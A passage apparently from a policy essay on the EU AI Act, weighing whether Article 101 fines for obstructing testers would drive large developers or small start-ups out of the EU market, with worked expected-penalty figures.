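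The other objection is that developers will keep their models out of a market with heavy penalties. Some have held products back from the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there months later than in the United States, and in 2024 Meta withheld models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. But both cases mainly concerned data protection, and Bard's absence was temporary. Neither shows that a company left because of penalties for obstructing testers.

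It would make no sense for the imaginary large developer to give up €5 billion a year to avoid an expected penalty of €60 million. The danger is greater for small model providers, because Article 101 doesn't set a lower maximum fine for them. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million, including €2 million from the EU, could in theory be fined €15 million. If the chance of that fine were 10%, the expected penalty would be €1.5 million, or three quarters of its yearly EU revenue. The Commission would be unlikely to demand that much, because the Act requires fines to be proportionate, but a cautious investor might still advise the start-up to sell elsewhere first.
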